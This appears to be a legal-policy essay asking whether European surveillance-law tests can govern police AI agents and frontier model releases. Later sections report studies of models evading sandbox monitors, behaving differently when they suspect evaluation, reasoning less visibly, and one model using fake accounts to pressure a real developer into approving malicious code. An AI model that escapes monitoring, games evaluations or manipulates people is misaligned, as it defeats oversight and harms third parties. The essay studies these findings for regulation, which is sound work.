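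In May 2025 a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, for an interim order to stop Meta from training its AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused four days before the training was due to start. Its preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and that users could object.

The case shows that a court can rule before training begins if someone outside the company knows the start date. Meta had told its European users the date in advance. Developers usually say little about a training run until they release the model, and by then a court can no longer prevent the training.

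Copyright claims have cost developers the most money but have done little to change their models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also had to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw or retrain any model. That November a Munich court went somewhat further, holding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and ordering the company to stop copying and reproducing them. OpenAI could appeal, and might comply with part of the order by filtering its models' answers.

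A regulator has taken a whole chatbot out of use faster than any of these courts. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a question about users' ages.

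## Whether the tests can be applied to frontier AI

The legality and proportionality tests developed around government surveillance, and hardly any lawsuits against AI developers have relied on them. The features that the surveillance cases shared help show whether the tests could be applied to a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models or a product built on one.

### What the judges could take for granted

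Judges in those cases seldom had to discuss five features of the systems before them:

- A public authority ran the system, so it had to justify itself under the Convention.
- The system had a defined use, such as comparing faces with a list or messages with search terms.
- The judges could point to an interference with somebody's rights, even if it lasted less than a second.
- The system stayed much the same while the case went through the courts.
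- The authority had a written policy that the judges could read and criticise.

How many of these features are still present with general-purpose AI depends on who uses it. In one hypothetical case, a police force uses an AI agent to sort intelligence. In another, a company releases a model to the public.

### A police force with an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step as it goes and using tools such as a database search. Suppose an English police force gives a commercial agent access to its intelligence reports, crime records and case files. Every morning the agent reads the new reports, links them to older ones and gives officers a ranked list of people to look into.

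The early steps are fairly easy to apply. The police force is a public authority no matter who built the model. The German Federal Constitutional Court treated the analysis of data that police already hold as a separate interference with people's rights, and an English court would probably do the same. For a legal basis, the force could cite the common law duty to prevent crime, as it would for facial recognition.

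Foreseeability is harder because the agent can do many different tasks. London's police could limit their cameras to three situations because the cameras do only one thing. An officer can ask the agent in ordinary English to find links between burglaries, and a minute later ask it which residents of an estate are likely to turn violent. The public would learn little from a general policy on "using the agent", so the force would have to list the permitted tasks and state for each one which records the agent may search and whom it may name. That would be tedious, but the Court of Appeal asked for something similar from South Wales Police.

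Even a good policy may not control the agent. An officer who breaks a rule can be disciplined, whereas a model receives the rule as text in its instructions and usually follows it. Suppose the force handles 200,000 reports a year and the agent wrongly draws on witness statements in one of every thousand. The force would break its own policy 200 times a year without anyone deciding to. In his formula, Lord Sumption warned against powers whose scope depends on the will of the people who apply them, and here the scope would depend partly on how a model behaves. A court could sensibly distinguish between an instruction not to use witness statements and a database that never gives the agent access to them. Only the database restriction deserves the weight that judges gave to automatic deletion in South Wales.

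The bulk interception rulings also assumed that reading takes people and time. In the British system, according to the European Court of Human Rights, complex searches produced an index, and analysts could examine only the items on it. GCHQ did not have the capacity to read everything it collected. An AI agent could read all of a police force's files overnight. If a court decided that software does not examine what it reads, the strict safeguards for examination would apply only after the agent had drawn conclusions about everyone in the files. The German judges' approach weighs against such a decision, because they considered an intrusion more serious the more the software does on its own.

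The European Court of Human Rights may not take this up for years. In a paper published in June 2026, Duroy and Scheinin counted one judgment by the court on facial recognition and none on software that analyses video footage.

Even if a police force has commissioned a good bias test, the result is weak evidence about a new version of the model with different training. The Court of Appeal held that a force cannot delegate its equality duty, so it would have to test again after a significant update. The force could negotiate a contract that lets it keep one version for as long as the supplier offers it, and test the next version before switching.

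At the proportionality stage, a judge could ask all four of the usual questions. The agent's log of its searches may even be better evidence than an officer's memory, but it may not show why the agent ranked one person above another. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this and other means of checking on models are becoming less dependable. For example, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

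A model that can do this much silently could justify a ranking with fluent reasons that had little to do with how it produced the ranking. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that we must not accept AI that nobody can scrutinise in exchange for more capable AI. The police can partly address this problem by having an officer check whether the underlying reports justify suspicion by themselves. This check protects the people at the top of the list, but not a victim whose report the agent ranked so low that no officer opened it.

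The existing tests can therefore handle this case. A police force that connected an agent to all its records before writing the policy would probably fail them, but a narrower tool would pass if access were restricted and each version were tested afresh.

### A company with a new model

Suppose a British company trains a frontier model, uses it internally for some weeks and then prepares to sell it. Someone who fears that the model will help people make biological weapons asks the High Court to stop the release under Article 8.

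The claim fails at the outset because the company is private. The Human Rights Act does apply to private bodies that carry out public functions, but that would cover a company running a prison and almost certainly not one selling a chatbot.

Parliament could remove that obstacle, but the legality test would still make little sense for a company. A public authority needs a legal basis for interfering with people's rights, so a judge can ask what that basis is. A company doesn't need one, because private parties may do whatever the law does not forbid. Asking whether its release of a model is "in accordance with the law" would only be asking whether it broke some other law.

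The demand for published rules that limit discretion is easier to apply to frontier AI, and leading developers already publish some. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses threats one by one and covers the review that takes place before staff may use a new model. It also lists changes to the company's thresholds for the automation of AI research and for help with developing new chemical and biological weapons. A police force can change its policy too, but it must do so rationally, and a court will normally hold it to the old policy until then. Nobody can hold a company to a voluntary threshold unless a statute or contract provides otherwise.

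The interference is also hard to identify. Training comes closest to the surveillance cases, since the company collects data about particular people. After release, millions of users do unrelated things with the model. The claimant fears an attack that may never happen, so there is a risk but no interference yet.

Part of the proportionality test would still be useful. A judge could ask whether the company had a less dangerous way to achieve its aim, such as selling to vetted laboratories first or withholding one capability. The test breaks down at the final step, when the judge weighs the risks against the benefits. Suppose the company puts the chance that its model contributes to an attack killing a million people at one in 100,000. That is ten expected deaths, which the model's medical uses might easily outweigh. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A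 judge would have no reliable way to choose between those estimates, and an average describes such an event poorly anyway.

By the time a court issued a final ruling, the company would probably have moved on to newer systems. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year.

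### Who would approve a model, and who would check

The Strasbourg court wrote its eight interception criteria as a list of what national law must define, so a legislature could use them as an outline for a statute on frontier AI. The table adapts them to four stages of a model's life cycle.

| Criterion | Training | Internal use | Release | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grounds | Safeguards match the abilities expected | Listed tasks | Safeguards match the abilities measured | No new danger beyond what was approved |
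| 2. Who may be affected | People whose data the developer may use | People whose data the model can reach | Permitted users and uses | Any new group or use |
| 3. Authorisation | Outside approval before the run | Outside approval before wide use | Outside approval after tests | Approval only above a set level of change |
| 4. Selection and use | Rules on choosing data | Limits on tools and access | Limits on what the model will do | New tests of those limits |
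| 5. Passing to others | Security against theft | Rules for contractors | Terms for firms that build on the model | Notice to those firms |
| 6. Duration and erasure | Approval lapses if the run outgrows the plan | Regular renewal | Power to withdraw the model | Power to restore the old version |
| 7. Supervision | Evaluators on site | Records of what the model did | Incident reports | Comparison between versions |
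| 8. Review afterwards | Complaints about data | Protected reports by staff | Claims by people harmed | Old versions kept as evidence |

The sixth criterion fits badly when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the company can never recall every copy. Nearly everything then depends on the approval before release. Requiring approval for every update would delay security fixes, but exempting all updates would let companies avoid approval by presenting a new model as an update.

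A company that approves its own model is in much the same position as the UK government, which failed the third criterion because it approved its own warrants. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

A review by outsiders is not necessarily independent. METR, the testing organisation, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. The company did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Still, the Strasbourg judges would hardly call an inspector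 independent if the agency under inspection could suppress the findings. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment, and its review, included in the company's report, is even less independent.

Leaving the decision to ministers is also risky. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their release, and the company shut off access to both. According to Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, the government acted after Amazon told it about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The concern may have been genuine, but the same government had blacklisted Anthropic less than four months earlier, and a judge later found that it had done so in retaliation. The body that approves models therefore needs to be independent of ministers as well as developers. A specialist agency whose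 heads serve fixed terms would suit the task better than a court, because it could run tests itself.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident, which is close to the Strasbourg sequence of approval, supervision and review. Supervision during use is becoming harder. In one AISI experiment, a model tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can do, while a monitor had access to its actions but not its written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried. The rate for earlier models was below 15 per cent. The model refused in 64 per cent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16 per cent of the total. The researchers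 tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. An inspector who relied only on such a monitor would still miss many escapes.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats the two worked cases very differently. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find people suspected of serious crimes listed in the Act. National law must also allow these uses, and a court or an independent authority must approve each one in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The Court of Appeal declined to require this kind of outside approval. Police may use the software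 only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for, so a list of 18,000 names in a crime hotspot would be very difficult to justify. The UK is outside the EU, so London's police do not have to comply.

The Act also covers the hypothetical police agent, at least in part, because it classes systems that profile people during criminal investigations as high-risk. That classification brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A police force that repurposed a general-purpose product for such profiling could itself take on a provider's duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026.

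Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers and, since August 2026, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need anyone's approval to release one.

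European law therefore requires a judge or independent official to approve a few cameras on a street, but not a model that hundreds of millions of people may use. A practical reason for this is that a camera operation has a place, a time and a target, which a judge can assess in an afternoon.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new or substantially changed model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

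SB 53 comes closest to judicial review where it requires a developer to follow its own framework. But the developer decides most of what the framework contains, so a company could meet this requirement by following a lax one. Critics who accuse the Strasbourg court of examining only procedure could make the same complaint about SB 53.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlines a much stronger proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It is a federal law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. According to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter article on the essay, developers would have to assess a model when they began to train it or use it internally. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would then examine the model, and the government could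 block a training run as well as a release. Parekh compares this to a licence to train.

It is also the proposal that best matches the third criterion. Neither the EU nor California requires outside approval before training.

The waiting period would apply before a much stronger new model could help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days, as Parekh notes in an earlier article. By METR's estimate of AI progress, 90 days is about four-fifths of the time it takes for the length of task that models can complete to double, and 14 days is about an eighth. An agency could run useful tests in three months, but in two weeks it could do little more than check the company's own tests.

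Amodei also wants courts to keep their present role. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own.

### Courts that review the regulator

If a law gave an agency the power to approve or stop models, several of the problems in the company case would disappear. The agency would be a public authority, and its decision would have a date, written reasons and a file of evidence, and would concern one version of one model. A judge would decide only whether the agency had understood its powers, considered the evidence and followed a fair procedure. The agency would decide whether the model was safe and make the tangled trade-offs that Fuller thought unsuitable for courts.

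Developers would probably be the first to sue. In the EU, a company could argue that an order to withdraw its model disproportionately limited its freedom to conduct a business, which the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The company would be relying on the same proportionality test that campaigners have used against the police.

A developer will sometimes deserve that protection. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. An agency that can block a training run could also use that power to punish a critic. According to Parekh, Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

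People who fear a model that the agency has approved would find it harder to bring a case. In the EU, an outsider who challenges such a decision must usually show that it concerns them directly and individually, which someone who shares a risk with the whole population cannot do. American claimants would have to show that the harm they fear is certainly impending, as *Clapper* requires. English law is less strict, because a campaign group with a "sufficient interest" can bring an ordinary judicial review even when it could not sue as a victim under the Human Rights Act.

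This imbalance could gradually push an agency toward approving doubtful models, since refusing a model can bring a lawsuit from a rich company while approving one brings no lawsuit. A statute could correct this by letting public interest groups challenge approvals in court.

Judges would also review some questions more closely than others. The appeals court in Washington deferred to the Pentagon on national security, and a regulator that gave national security reasons could expect similar deference. American judges defer less on the meaning of a statute. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a vague phrase such as "dangerous capability" would soon lead to litigation.

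A 60- to 90-day wait would leave enough time for an interim order, which took 17 days in Anthropic's California case, but not for a full ruling, which took almost six months there.

### Suing the state for doing too little

The Convention sometimes requires governments to protect people from dangers posed by private companies and other private parties. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, nearly two years after experts had warned of the danger. The Strasbourg court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities in a way that fits the level of risk.

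*KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024) extended the duty to a danger that threatens almost everyone. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which brings more of the heatwaves that kill older people. The judges found a violation of Article 8 by 16 votes to one. They held that a state must set targets and a timetable, define how much it may still emit, and keep its plans up to date. Switzerland had not set such a limit and had missed an earlier target. The judges gave states little discretion over whether to act but a great deal over how, the reverse of their approach to bulk interception.

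In an AI case, claimants would argue that a state violates Article 8 if it lets companies train and release dangerous models without effective licensing or supervision. They would face objections about causation, proof and the court's mandate.

*KlimaSeniorinnen* helps claimants on causation. The judges required only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not proof that Swiss action would have prevented it, and they rejected the argument that one country's emissions make no difference. This reasoning fits AI less well. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the same warming, and governments can count the tonnes, whereas one AI model might cause a disaster and a hundred others none. Most leading developers are also in the United States or China, which are not parties to the Convention. Claimants would have a better chance against a state that hosts a developer, such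 as the UK with Google DeepMind or France with Mistral.

Courts might never reach these tests, because claimants must first show that they are entitled to sue. In the Swiss climate case, four women who brought claims individually failed to show that climate change affected them seriously enough. Only their association could sue, under a rule that the judges tied to the special features of climate change.

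The most difficult objection concerns proof. The Swiss case rested on reports from the UN's climate panel, whose main conclusions governments approve line by line. AI has no equally settled body of evidence. In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), about toxic waste near Naples, the court accepted that there was a serious and genuine risk without proof that the pollution had caused any particular illness. But people had been dumping and burning waste there for decades, while claimants in an AI case would have to rely largely on tests of models.

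Those tests are losing some of their value because models often suspect they are being tested. AISI found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

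A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. Anthropic's audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

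An incident in July 2026 shows why this matters to a court. During a security test by AISI, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the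 improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

A judge could therefore give real weight to bad behaviour in a test and much less to good behaviour. This makes the burden of proof very important, because claimants who must show that a model is dangerous may fail for lack of evidence, and so may a developer that must show its model is safe. Under the duty to protect, the burden falls largely on the claimants, but a licensing law could put it on the developer.

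The objection that courts lack a mandate is partly political. Tim Eicke, the British judge who dissented in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, thought the majority had gone beyond what the Convention allows a court to do. Two months later, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country had already done enough. The judges in the climate case could build on targets that governments had accepted in the Paris Agreement. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, contains general principles rather than targets. At most, a court could reasonably order a state to have a working system for assessing and controlling the risk, leaving the state to choose the system.

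### Rulings and statutes that would settle it

People who want to apply the surveillance tests to AI can point out that the European Court of Human Rights adapted its telephone-tapping rules to bulk interception in 2021. Courts could adapt again, and waiting for legislation has drawbacks. Amodei's main complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, is that political institutions move slowly compared with AI.

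However, Duroy and Scheinin regard the 2021 adaptation as a surrender, and a court could repeat it by approving AI companies' safety policies without being able to test the models. The tests also require someone to justify an interference, but no victim can bring a case over a disaster that has not happened.

The argument that the tests can be applied to frontier AI is stronger for public bodies that use it, because all the necessary law exists and only its application is uncertain. A ruling from the UK Supreme Court or the European Court of Human Rights could settle whether software that reads everyone's file counts as examining those people, and whether an approval lapses when the supplier changes the model. If the answer to both is yes, police could not treat an AI agent as just another search tool.

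The argument against applying these tests to companies holds until a statute creates a decision that a court can review. The statute would need to require each significantly different model to be approved by a body independent of developers and ministers. It would also have to put the burden of proof on the developer, let judges see confidential test results, and allow outsiders to challenge an approval. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any US federal law has to survive a presidential veto, and the administration prefers light regulation. In Europe, claimants could try the duty to protect first, but they would need the European Court of Human Rights to extend the Swiss ruling from a danger that scientists can measure to one they are still learning how to test.
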